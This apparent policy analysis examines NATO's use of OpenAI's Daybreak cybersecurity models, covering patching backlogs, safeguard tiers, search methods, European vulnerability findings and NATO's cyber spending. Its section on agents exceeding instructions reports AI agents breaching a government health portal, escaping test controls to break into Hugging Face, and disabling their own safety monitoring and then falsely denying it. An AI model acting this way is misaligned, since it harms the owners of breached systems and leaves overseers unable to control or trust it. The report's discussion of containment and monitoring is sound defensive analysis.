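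The NSA's outage was different because the director of national intelligence attributed it to the patching of flaws that AI had found. This is one official's explanation of one outage, and it does not show that hurried patching caused the others. But the NSA has some of the most skilled security staff in the world, so if hurried patching can take down its systems, NATO should expect the same risk.

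Defenders sometimes take their own systems offline to protect them. Canada took down its export portal while it put protective measures in place, and restored it by 28 November. It warned that it might also take public web pages offline while it applied patches, according to The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026). A few days' interruption usually matters less for a public website than for a system in use during a military operation.

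AI can speed up the search for flaws without speeding up every later step. An organisation that finds 30 flaws a week and can safely patch 40 has no backlog. If it starts searching with AI and finds 60 a week, but can still test and install patches for only 40, the queue grows by 20 flaws a week. If staff work through the queue in order, the wait for a newly found flaw, in weeks, is the length of the queue divided by 40.

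| Weeks since the AI search began | Flaws found | Flaws patched | Flaws waiting | Wait for a newly found flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 240 | 160 | 80 | 2 weeks |
| 12 | 720 | 480 | 240 | 6 weeks |
| 26 | 1,560 | 1,040 | 520 | 13 weeks |
| 52 | 3,120 | 2,080 | 1,040 | 26 weeks |

After a year, the organisation is finding twice as many flaws as before and patching a third more, yet each new flaw waits 26 weeks for a patch. The 1,040 waiting flaws were there all along, so the organisation is not necessarily less safe than before it found them. But if attackers can run similar models on the same software, they may find many of the same flaws during the wait.

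Suppose the managers respond by shortening the tests so that staff have time for 60 patches a week. With careful testing, one patch in 200 caused an outage. With hurried testing, one in 50 does, and each outage takes as much staff time to repair as ten patches. The team then manages only 50 patches a week, because those patches cause one outage and repairing it takes up the rest of the team's time. The backlog still grows, by 10 patches a week instead of 20, and outages rise from about ten a year to 52.

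Sorting the queue by urgency works better than rushing through it. If only six of the 60 flaws found each week are urgent, staff can patch all six that week and let the minor ones wait. The time that urgent flaws have been open is then a better measure of danger than the total backlog. This approach depends heavily on correct triage. If staff mistake one of the six for a minor flaw each week, they patch the other five and have 35 patches a week left for the ordinary queue, so a dangerous flaw that joins that queue at the end of the first year would wait about 30 weeks.

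The example is pessimistic in one respect, since old software contains a limited number of flaws that a given model can find. The first search may find many flaws and later ones far fewer. If the organisation's weekly finds fell back to 30 after the first year, it could clear ten old flaws a week and would need two more years to get through the 1,040. A better model released during those two years could push the weekly finds up again.

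## NATO's work with OpenAI

The fullest public record of NATO's practice concerns its work with OpenAI. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it works with NCIA to provide its advanced cybersecurity models to "NATO's core institutions", and that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in this work. OpenAI has a commercial interest in making these claims, but NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, supplied a statement for the announcement, so the agency was at least willing to be associated with them.

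"Core institutions" most naturally means the headquarters, commands and agencies whose networks NCIA runs. OpenAI also mentions protecting "Allied networks", which could include member governments' networks, which NCIA does not defend.

In March OpenAI was considering a deal to put its models on NATO's unclassified networks, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gave the impression that the deal would cover all of NATO's networks, but a spokesperson corrected him. If the November arrangement grew out of those talks, it probably started with unclassified systems. But the March plan was for AI in general, so the two may be separate.

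### What 300 billion tokens measures

OpenAI's "up to" figure describes NATO's busiest month, not a typical one. The statement would be true even if NATO used 300 billion tokens in one month and 20 billion in each of the next five, an average of about 67 billion a month. *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not say which period the figure covers. The peak could come from steady growth or from a single large scan.

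OpenAI counted "raw input and output tokens", which cover the text a model reads and the text it writes. Suppliers often charge less for text that a model has just processed, so "raw" probably means that OpenAI counted such repeats in full. Repeats can make up most of the total. For example, an agent might start with 50,000 tokens of program code and add 1,000 tokens of notes and test results at each step. If the model rereads everything at every step, a 100-step search uses about 10 million tokens and a 500-step search about 150 million. At those rates, 300 billion tokens would be enough for 30,000 of the short searches or 2,000 of the long ones, all on the same amount of code.

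Some of the tokens may have been used to investigate suspicious activity rather than to search for weaknesses, because Daybreak, the programme through which NATO gets the models, covers both. An agent reading a week of server records for signs of an intruder could use a great many tokens. A high total is also not evidence of success, since an agent that repeats steps without making progress uses more tokens than one that finds the flaw at once.

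Zorz reported that, as NCIA uses the models more, Browne expects to learn how many tokens the work takes and what drives the cost, which will help the agency "evaluate competing solutions". The bill depends on which models NATO used and on what terms.

### Who gets Daybreak, and what it unlocks

NATO is one of many organisations with access to Daybreak. Individuals, companies and governments can all apply, and by September the programme had about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including cybersecurity companies, defence bodies and police forces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI checks who each applicant is, what work it plans and what could go wrong, and a contract alone does not guarantee approval.

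The programme lets users secure software while they are writing it, defend running systems (by hunting for intruders or analysing malicious programs, for example), and carry out what OpenAI calls "authorized offensive testing", which includes penetration tests and writing exploits. In every case they must own or operate the system or have explicit permission to test it. NCIA could search a mail server it runs in Mons, but it would need Germany's permission to search one belonging to the German army. Users may not share their access with outsiders. NCIA serves other NATO bodies, so those bodies presumably count as insiders under its arrangement with OpenAI.

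OpenAI vets users because a defender's request can look exactly like an attacker's. Either might ask whether an overlong calendar invitation could make a mail server run commands. When ordinary users ask such things, software around the model may block requests that look dangerous, or the model may refuse because of its training. Many defenders complained of high refusal rates from frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

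Daybreak relaxes these safeguards at two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the screening for some general-purpose models. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security work, which refuse fewer requests.

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
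| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often the company's models comply with advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% under Red. Blue is therefore almost no help to a team that wants a working exploit, though it helps with reading code, sorting reports and checking patches.

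The test measured whether models would comply with requests, not how well they did the work. Another OpenAI test scored models on how well they found and reported flaws in a program. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI believes is because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. An organisation that mainly wants flaws found and clearly described might lose little by staying with Blue.

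OpenAI describes what NATO receives as "advanced cybersecurity models", and Tucker's headline calls them the company's most advanced. Both descriptions suggest Red but could also cover Blue. The difference matters because Blue customers use GPT-6.2 Astra with its ordinary safeguards, whereas the model broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network with its safeguards off.

Approval does not relax any restrictions until an administrator enables the controls, which are off by default. NATO would need a separate agreement to prevent OpenAI from keeping a record of NATO's requests, and therefore of the weak points in NATO's networks.

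### A search, step by step

The public evidence about NATO itself covers only the start of the process. NATO has the models, and its defenders use AI to find weaknesses, as Konkel and DiMolfetta reported. Public accounts of the later steps describe only Daybreak in general. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* gives the most detailed account, describing how the company searched its own systems with more than 250 staff. We can illustrate the method with the invented mail server, whose code copies the title of a calendar invitation into 256 bytes of memory without checking that the title fits.

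A person sets the scope by deciding which systems the agent may access, what it may do to them and when. The model can help by combining equipment records, settings and lists of responsible staff into a map of what exists. It can also draft a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and where outside data enters it. Daybreak's rules require permission from every user, so NATO must take this step in some form, but it has not described how it gives that permission.

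**Reading code and settings.** The model traces data that an outsider controls as it moves through the program. In the mail server, it would follow the title's stated length from the arriving invitation to the instruction that copies the title, and notice that the program never compares that length with 256. People decide how much code is worth reading. OpenAI wrote much of the software it searched and had the source code, an advantage NATO often lacks. For a commercial product, NATO's agents might concentrate on the settings that NATO controls. After attacks on their systems, teams at American water utilities reviewed both code and configurations with OpenAI's help, and later confirmed fixes without interrupting the water supply.

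The agent writes down where the suspected flaw is, how an outsider could reach it and how serious it appears. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), people choose which findings to investigate, which changes to apply and what information to share.

To confirm a flaw, the agent starts an isolated copy of the server, sends it an invitation with an overlong title and records the crash. It then deletes the copy so that one test cannot distort the next. OpenAI reproduced 19.5% of its findings this way, and 0.81% of those were false positives. The findings it could not reproduce were not all false. Some tests fail because the copy lacks a setting or service that the real system has, and OpenAI had to learn to distinguish these failures from attacks that do not work. Testing on a copy may be the hardest step for NATO to imitate, because a faithful copy of a classified network needs the same protection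 as the original. People have to decide what the copy may contain and what it may connect to.

During triage, the model merges repeated reports, ranks the rest and suggests who should fix each one. OpenAI identified 37% of its findings as duplicates and stopped passing reports to its engineers until the merging improved. The model's early severity ratings were too broad and changed with the wording of its instructions, so staff wrote stricter rules and checked samples by hand. Its suggestions about who should fix a flaw improved until 90.6% were accepted. At NATO, a person would have to add information that isn't in the code, such as whether a commander needs the mail server during an operation next week.

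In OpenAI's own search, agents wrote all the patches and tested each one on the copy to check that the attack now failed and the software still worked normally. People reviewed the patches before installing them. OpenAI later had to undo 0.53% of its fixes, which is a good rate for a company changing its own software. For a supplier's product, NATO's agents could at most draft a temporary block and a suggested correction, and a NATO official would decide what to tell the supplier.

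After the patch is installed, the agent retests the system by repeating the original attack. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* warns against skipping this step, and OpenAI found that some accepted patches had not reached every machine in its own systems. A person closes the case, and OpenAI still does not let agents reopen cases automatically because they cannot yet reliably tell a failed fix from a delayed one.

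These are a supplier's figures for its own tools, used on its own systems by staff who know both well, so NATO should expect worse results at first. OpenAI's work with outside software projects may be a better guide. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that the company and its partners identified 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects and produced 661 patches. Maintainers accepted 458 of these, or about one for every four issues. Some of the remaining issues will turn out to be false or trivial, and others have yet to be dealt with. Experts checked these findings and the code was open to everyone, so the gap between issues found and patches accepted may be even larger for NATO where a supplier holds the code.

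People have also handed far more of the work to the agent over the past year. In October 2025 OpenAI released Aardvark, an earlier agent that read code, tested suspected flaws and proposed fixes. People had to verify and install every fix, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new agent hunts software bugs like a human* (2025). By September 2026 OpenAI described staff as having moved towards "setting boundaries, handling exceptions, and checking outcomes".

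### Crossed Swords and the attacker's skill

NATO-linked teams practised with such agents at Crossed Swords 2026, the exercise in Tucker's report. The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence held it in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November, with more than 250 specialists from over 40 countries, including some outside NATO. For the first time, the organisers ran a separate training track on AI agents, where participants built, ran and evaluated them. They used both Daybreak and models running locally, according to Spider's Web's *ChatGPT idzie do wojska. NATO ujawnia potężną współpracę z OpenAI* (2026). The local models may particularly interest NATO for classified networks that have no internet connection.

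*NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the exercise as training in offensive cyber operations, combined with military action outside the networks. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about how NCIA searches its own systems, but it does show that specialists from many member countries have now built and supervised agents with the tools NCIA uses. EconoTimes adds that the training emphasised human oversight. The accounts do not report how well the agents performed.

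An offensive exercise is still useful to defenders, because attackers and defenders need the same skills to find a flaw and show that it is dangerous. For example, OpenAI reports that it used GPT-5.6-Cyber to study V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model found two unknown flaws that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and get past one of V8's protective barriers. In one of them, V8 skipped a safety check when it converted a value to a whole number, which could produce a far larger number than the program expected. The program might then read or overwrite memory belonging to something else. OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

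On 12 November, OpenAI introduced two companion products, one that automates penetration tests and another that speeds up the preparation of fixes, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026).

A defender has permission to test the network, can often see its settings and sometimes its code, and doesn't need to hide. But an attacker needs only one way in and never has to repair anything. Since both may find the same flaw, better tools for finding flaws help the defender more than the attacker mainly when repairs are quick.

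The shared skill also creates a temptation to keep flaws secret. If NATO's agents found the flaw in the mail server and an adversary's army used the same product, the exploit that proved the danger to NATO would also work against the adversary. A member's intelligence service might then prefer that nobody told the supplier. While the flaw stayed secret, every NATO server, hospital and bank that used the product would remain exposed. Daybreak's rules cover permission to test a system but do not settle how long a government may keep its findings to itself.

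### When agents exceed their instructions

The main objection to letting agents search NATO's networks is that they may do more than anyone asked, and OpenAI's own disclosures strongly support this objection. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

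In July, research models that OpenAI was testing escaped the test's controls and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used exposed passwords or keys and combined several vulnerabilities to move from one connected system to the next. This is close to what a penetration tester does, except that the models had no permission. OpenAI has since said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

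ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence, in which an agent keeps removing obstacles to its task past the point where it should stop, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. For NATO, the motive would matter less than the result, because an agent that switches off a network's alarms to finish a scan leaves the network as exposed as one that does so for a worse reason.

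Security work makes the problem harder because trying passwords is part of a penetration tester's job, while an agent that translates documents has no reason to try one it finds. An agent searching NATO's mail server might find an administrator's password that also opens a linked Norwegian system. Logging in would be the quickest way to prove that the password is dangerous, but it would also be an unauthorised entry into an ally's network. Daybreak removes some of the safeguards that might have stopped the agent. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment", meaning that the user or the model may be at fault.

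OpenAI is trying to reduce overreach partly through better training. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the company's newest security model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should make overreach rarer, but a command responsible for military networks needs limits that hold even when training fails.

OpenAI recommends that customers run agents in isolated environments, away from sensitive live systems and the open internet, and regularly test whether the isolation holds. Customers should set the permitted systems and actions in settings that the software enforces, instead of relying on instructions that the agent has to interpret. OpenAI also recommends an automatic reviewer, which can check risky actions before they happen and block them.

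Isolation is the most valuable of these safeguards because it does not depend on the agent's judgment. But the models in the Hugging Face case were also supposed to be contained, so NATO would have to test its own barriers by attacking them before relying on them, and keep working passwords out of the agents' reach. Given the October cases, the monitoring should also run on a separate system that the agents have no permission to change. The automatic reviewer is useful against obvious mistakes, but it can approve the wrong action, so a person should still approve anything that would alter a live network. The agreement with OpenAI should set a limit, in hours, for telling NATO that an agent has gone somewhere it should not have, because a three-month wait, as in the Medicare case, would be far too long.

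However, an agent confined to copies of the network would miss flaws that probably exist only on the real one, such as an old password in a shared folder or a forgotten test machine. These are among the flaws that NATO could fix fastest. A reasonable compromise would let agents read settings on the live network without changing anything, and try out attacks only on copies.

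## What European agencies found with similar tools

NATO has not published how many flaws its AI search has found. The most similar cases with figures come from two European Union bodies, which reviewed 27 software projects, and a Polish team that studied the software in one company's routers. Agencies in France and Germany also have access to Daybreak, the programme through which NATO gets OpenAI's models, but Zorz gives no results for them.

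### The European Union's review

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, carried out the review with CERT-EU, which helps EU institutions prevent and respond to cyberattacks. They used several frontier models, including OpenAI's, and tools such as a security plug-in for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them as real, which works out to 84.

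Maintainers are good judges of such reports because they know what their code is supposed to do. They also have little reason to be lenient, since every report they accept means more work for them. But they can confirm that a mistake exists without showing that an attacker could exploit it, and Zorz does not say which standard they applied.

The 84 confirmed issues come to about three per project. Zorz does not sort them by severity, so they could be mostly serious or mostly trivial. He does not sort them by model either, so OpenAI's models, which NATO uses, may have done better or worse than 95%.

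ENISA also used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and fixes are available for all four. Zorz does not name the products or say how severe the flaws are. The four may be among the 84, so adding the two numbers could count some flaws twice. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI publicised examples of this kind in its announcement about NATO. As a supplier, OpenAI has an incentive to choose successful examples.

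The figures for the 27 projects come from a November report by ENISA and CERT-EU, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026). The review was limited to source code and did not test live applications, according to The Defiant, another news site that Fox and Lion cites. A model that reads source code can find a missing length check, but not a factory password that an institution left on the server running that code.

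CERT-EU had already tried a broader kind of search. Its *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, published in April 2026, describes a system of AI agents that works through the stages of a penetration test. The agents explore the target, read its source code, look for flaws, try to exploit them, and write patches and a report. Each agent specialises in one type of vulnerability, has access to the whole target environment and can decide for itself what to investigate. The agents share a record of their discoveries, so if one finds a leaked password, another can use it to get further into the target.

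CERT-EU reports that this system "consistently" found real, exploitable flaws in production-grade applications, but does not say how many. It says it told the maintainers about all of them. CERT-EU built the system from publicly available models and concludes that well-resourced attackers could build something similar, if they have not already.

### Six flaws in RouterOS

The Polish case involves fewer flaws, but the team explained its method in much more detail. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, examined RouterOS, the operating system on routers made by the Latvian company MikroTik. Routers direct traffic between networks, so an intruder who controls one may be able to watch or redirect its traffic.

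CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026) reports six vulnerabilities and describes the three most important, two of which scored 9.2 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. One of these two was in SSH, a protocol that administrators use to log in to machines remotely. A user can log in over SSH with a pair of keys. The router stores the public key, and the user proves that they hold the matching private key. RouterOS did not compare the whole stored public key with the one presented at login, so an attacker who knew a username and part of that user's public key could construct a different key and log in as that user.

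The other flaw with a score of 9.2 was in how RouterOS handled usernames. If a name began with a forbidden character, an attacker could choose the rest of it to give the session full control of the router. CERT Polska (2026) lists this flaw in releases of both RouterOS 6, starting with 6.0.0, and RouterOS 7.

The remaining flaw, with a score of 8.8, was in a service that measures connection speed. Without logging in, an attacker could put a connection into a state that the router should have allowed only after login. Combined with two other mistakes in the code, this let the attacker read parts of the router's memory or force the router to restart.

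An attacker who could reach a router's SSH service could take full control of the router by combining the username flaw with another of the six. CERT Polska named this combination MikroTrick.

The team used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained through an OpenAI programme for government agencies. The researchers first built an isolated laboratory of MikroTik machines, prepared documentation of how RouterOS works, wrote rules for safe testing and chose which parts of the software to search. The agent then created and restored test machines, compared versions of RouterOS, read technical standards and the finished program code, and wrote scripts to demonstrate suspected flaws.

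One especially effective method was to treat a protocol as a series of stages and check what happened when the agent skipped a stage, repeated one or took them in the wrong order. In the speed-test flaw, for example, a connection could skip the login. The method suits an agent because the number of cases grows quickly with the number of stages. Five stages can occur in 120 different orders, even without skips or repeats, and a human tester would soon tire of trying them.

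The researchers checked every suspected flaw on a real RouterOS system, repeated the test on a clean machine and assessed what an attacker could gain. They also ran negative controls, which are tests that should fail if the suspected flaw is the true cause. For example, if a script appears to break in with a specially written username, the tester runs it again with an ordinary one. If the script still reports success, the script is probably faulty.

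According to CERT Polska, people spent the most effort on preparing useful background on RouterOS, designing the laboratory, choosing directions, verifying results and discarding false conclusions. The models greatly sped up the analysis between these stages. CERT Polska's September announcement covers the six flaws that passed the checks but doesn't give the hours worked or the number of false leads, so readers can't calculate a confirmation rate from it.

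The models in this case are no longer the best available, so the same team might find more flaws today with the same effort.

MikroTik released fixes and, for the first time, sent a phone notification to customers who had its app. Attackers had begun using the flaws by 2 September, the day before the fixes came out, according to eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH* (2026). CERT Polska's announcement does not explain how the attackers learned of the flaws, and they may have found them independently. MikroTik was presumably already working on the fixes by then, so the defenders had probably found the flaws early enough to report them but too late to protect every customer.

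CERT Polska obtained confirmation that the fixes stop the attacks it had seen. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the exploit came from real attackers. But the fixes don't remove an intruder who is already inside, so CERT Polska told administrators to look for unknown accounts and scripts after updating. The fixed versions also search for some known signs of tampering, though a router that shows none of them may still have an intruder. CERT Polska also could not rule out other, unknown flaws in RouterOS.

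### What a 95% confirmation rate measures

A confirmation rate is the share of assessed findings that were confirmed, which was 84 of 88 in the EU's case. It estimates how likely a reported flaw is to be real, and a high rate saves defenders a lot of work. By contrast, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that AI had made up 54 of 55 published vulnerabilities from one source. The fake flaws had CVE numbers and had reached the US government's official database, and one still had the maximum severity score of 10. The EU review is good evidence that competent teams can avoid this problem.

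But the rate covers only the findings that maintainers assessed. Zorz does not report how many the models produced in total. If they produced 300, for example, and maintainers assessed 88, the true rate could be anywhere from 28%, if every unassessed finding was false, to 99%, if every one was real. The agencies may well have sent the most convincing findings first. Even if they chose the 88 at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

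Other large searches have produced lower percentages, partly because they count different things.

Trail of Bits, an American security company, counts every report it has filed with open-source projects, including those closed during triage. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* gives early results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, six weeks after the company began sharing it with selected organisations. CERT-EU cites figures from the first half of 2025 for XBOW, an automated penetration tester.

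| Search | Findings counted | Confirmed | Share confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA and CERT-EU | 88 assessed by maintainers | 84 | 95% | Not reported |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 reported | 1,357 | 67% | 466 |
| Anthropic and partners | 6,202 rated or suspected serious | More than 1,500 | At least 24% | Almost 100 |
| XBOW | About 1,060 reported | 130 confirmed and resolved | 12% | 130 |

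This table is a poor basis for ranking the tools. Most of Anthropic's unconfirmed findings were probably still awaiting review, and the company expected the confirmed total to rise as high as 3,900. XBOW's 130 excludes flaws that companies had accepted but not yet fixed. If ENISA and CERT-EU had divided their 84 by everything the models reported, their percentage might have been much closer to the others.

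### Flaws missed and hours spent

A confirmation rate also leaves out the flaws a tool missed. In this invented example, two tools search the same software, which contains 1,000 flaws. One tool reports only near-certain flaws, and the other reports anything suspicious. Each report takes three hours to check.

| | Cautious tool | Eager tool |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 100 | 1,000 |
| Findings confirmed | 95 | 600 |
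| Confirmation rate | 95% | 60% |
| Flaws missed | 905 | 400 |
| Share of all flaws found | 9.5% | 60% |
| Hours spent checking | 300 | 3,000 |
| Hours per confirmed flaw | 3.2 | 5 |

The cautious tool has a confirmation rate of 95% but misses more than 90% of the flaws. If 20 of the 1,000 flaws would let an outsider take control, it could miss all 20 and still have a 95% confirmation rate. The eager tool finds over six times as many flaws, but its reports take ten times as many hours to check. A team with only 300 hours would confirm 95 flaws with the cautious tool and about 60 with the eager one, assuming it checked the eager tool's reports in random order. The better choice depends on how many qualified people are available and, for classified networks, how many of them have security clearance.

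Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so testers must estimate the share they miss. One way is to plant known flaws in a program and count how many the tool finds. OpenAI's Aardvark found 92% of the known flaws in such a test, according to CERT-EU. That is a good result, but planted flaws may be easier to find than those that have escaped notice for years, and known flaws may have appeared in the model's training data.

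Another way to estimate how many flaws were missed is to compare two independent searches. If one model finds 40 real flaws, another finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the second model found half of the first model's flaws. It probably found about half of all the flaws too, so the total would be about 100. The two models together found 70, which leaves about 30 that both missed. ENISA and CERT-EU used several models, so they could make this estimate if they recorded which model found each flaw. The estimate would probably be too low, because models that learned from similar text are likely to overlook similar mistakes.

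Neither European case includes a figure for the hours people spent on each confirmed flaw. CERT-EU warns that models can invent vulnerabilities, misjudge severity and propose patches that cause new problems, so checking remains slow even when the search is fast. Much of this work falls to people outside the agency running the search. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of flaws in January 2026. In April HackerOne, a company that runs such reward schemes, suspended new submissions to one of its programmes after AI reports, some good and some bad, overwhelmed the people handling them.

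### What carries over to NATO

The results carry over best to software that anyone can download or buy. NATO could examine such a product much as CERT Polska examined RouterOS, in a laboratory with no classified data. The Polish team worked from the finished program, so NATO could find serious flaws without the supplier's source code. NATO also benefits when others find flaws, because a fix that a company issues after a Polish or EU report is available to all its customers.

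Software written specially for NATO is harder to judge from these cases. CERT Polska put much of its effort into giving the models background on a commercial product with many users. Fewer people understand a custom military system, its documentation may be classified, and a model is unlikely to have learned about it in training, so preparing the search could take much longer. But such a system may also contain more easily found flaws, since fewer outsiders have looked for them. If the contract gives NATO the source code, its AI agents could also read the program directly, as the models did in the EU review.

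A confirmation rate for such a system would also depend on who checked the findings. The only people able to judge a finding might work for the contractor that wrote the software, which has a reason to dispute flaws if it must repair them at its own expense. NATO would need its own staff to check the disputed cases.

Flaws in old systems may be harder to fix than to find. ENISA (2026) warned in July that AI worsens the problems of products whose suppliers have ended support or will soon do so. MikroTik issued a fix for RouterOS 6 as well as the newer version 7, but if a supplier has abandoned a product, no fix will come, and NATO can only isolate the system, restrict who uses it or replace it. ENISA also expects more frequent patches to interrupt service more often, which would add to the patching backlog that a faster search can create.

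The EU's 95% figure applies least well to errors in configuration and access rights, because the review covered only source code. CERT-EU's agents and the UK AI Security Institute's test show that models can find weaknesses in running systems, but neither produced a confirmation rate for such findings. CERT-EU lists configuration errors and weak login controls among the problems behind the vast majority of real breaches. It also found that flaws in internet-facing software were attackers' most damaging way into EU bodies for the second year in a row. NATO therefore has good reason to search for both kinds of weakness.

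Errors in access rights are also harder to confirm than errors in code. A program that copies 5,000 bytes into a space for 256 is wrong whoever owns it. But if an agent reports that 40 officers from a finished exercise can still open a planning folder, only the folder's owner can say which of them still need it. If 35 do, the agent has found five errors, but its report could count as one correct finding or as five correct findings and 35 mistakes. NATO would have to decide how to count such reports before it could calculate a meaningful accuracy rate.

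NATO could measure how much its agents miss by planting errors in a copy of one of its networks. Staff might introduce 50 errors, such as old passwords, excessive permissions and missing patches, keep the list secret from the team running the agents, and count how many the agents report. That count would be a better guide to how the agents perform on NATO's systems than a confirmation rate from 27 other software projects.

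## The tenfold rise in cyberdefense spending

The unnamed official claims that NATO's cyberdefense spending has risen tenfold, but very little supporting detail has been published. Neither the headline nor the summary of Konkel and DiMolfetta's report gives a starting year or a budget. InternetUA gives only rough amounts, from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Its source is probably Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, but the article does not quote him on spending.

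A rise from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars is not necessarily tenfold. A budget that grew from $90 million to $200 million would fit that description, but it would have only slightly more than doubled. Someone may even have derived one description from the other. If both descriptions are accurate, spending started at $20 million or more but below $100 million, and is now at least $200 million but below $1 billion.

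The starting year matters just as much. The table assumes that spending grew by the same percentage every year until it had risen tenfold.

| Length of the rise | Growth each year | Share of the increase that came in the last year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 216% | 76% |
| 3 years | 115% | 60% |
| 5 years | 58% | 41% |
| 10 years | 26% | 23% |
| 15 years | 17% | 16% |

According to RT, NATO has been introducing advanced AI models over the past year. If the tenfold rise in spending took ten years, AI would explain less than a quarter of it, even if all the spending added in the final year went to AI. If the rise took two years, AI could in principle explain most of it. These estimates assume steady growth, but real budgets grow unevenly, and one large purchase can distort a single year. Still, describing the tenfold rise as a reaction to AI assumes that it began recently, and NATO has not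 given a starting year.

### Common funding

NATO pays for its own networks mostly through common funding, to which each member contributes an agreed share based largely on the size of its economy. The money is divided into three parts.

The civil budget pays for the headquarters in Brussels and its staff. Members set it at €528.2 million for 2026, according to NATO. The military budget, €2.42 billion in the same year, covers the running costs of the military commands and some other shared bodies. The NATO Security Investment Programme pays for large shared projects, such as airfields, fuel pipelines and communications systems. Censor.NET's *NATO allocates 5.3 billion euros for 2026*, which relays an announcement by Ukraine's General Staff, puts total common funding at €5.3 billion. Subtracting the civil and military budgets leaves about €2.35 billion for the investment programme.

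According to NATO, members agreed in July 2026 to ceilings that raise common funding by as much as €1.2 billion, to €6.5 billion, in 2027. That increase would exceed NATO's entire cyber defence spending if that spending is still below $1 billion. But the ceilings cover everything NATO funds jointly, so they do not show how much of the increase will go to cyber defence. Cyber defence also competes with much more expensive projects, such as the €27 billion fuel supply programme that members approved on the same day.

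Total cyber defence spending is hard to extract from these budgets, partly because cyber defence can appear in any of the submissions NATO uses to draw them up. According to NATO's *The 2025-2029 Common Funding Resource Plan* (2024), military bodies submit their needs for the military budget and the investment programme, the members or agencies responsible for individual projects submit the requirements for those projects, and the headquarters staff submit a plan for the civil budget. A planning board assesses the submissions, and then the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat, decides.

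NCIA charges the bodies that use its services, so common funding usually reaches it through a customer. The investment programme might buy the invented mail server as part of a new network for a military command. The command would then pay NCIA out of the military budget to run the server and watch it for intruders. If the headquarters used the same server, the civil budget could pay part of the bill. Adding NCIA's costs to common funding would therefore count much of the money twice.

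The size of the increase also depends on what NATO counts as cyber defence. Suppose a new network costs €100 million, of which €20 million is for encryption and monitoring. NATO could record only the €20 million as cyber defence, or the full €100 million if the project's main purpose was to replace an unsafe network. Switching from the first method to the second would raise recorded cyber spending fivefold even if NATO bought nothing extra. Nothing suggests that NATO did this, but a tenfold rise means little unless the definition stayed the same throughout.

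Comparing the claim with the official budgets at least shows whether it is plausible. *European NATO defense spending rose by almost 20% in 2025* (Hallam, 2026) converts $574 billion to roughly €500 billion. At that rate, $200 million to $1 billion is about €170 million to €870 million, or between 3% and 16% of common funding in 2026. The lower end is easy to believe. The upper end is more than two thirds of what NCIA spent in 2025, and the agency also has to supply satellite links, software and office computers. Some cyber money goes elsewhere, so a figure near $1 billion is possible, but one in the low hundreds of millions fits the budgets better.

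### National spending and the 5% pledge

Members spend far more on their own forces than they pay into NATO's common budgets. The Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2026) expects European members and Canada to spend about $634 billion on defence in 2026 and the United States $850 billion. Common funding equals about $4 for every $1,000 of that total, and NATO's cyber defence would equal between 13 and 67 cents.

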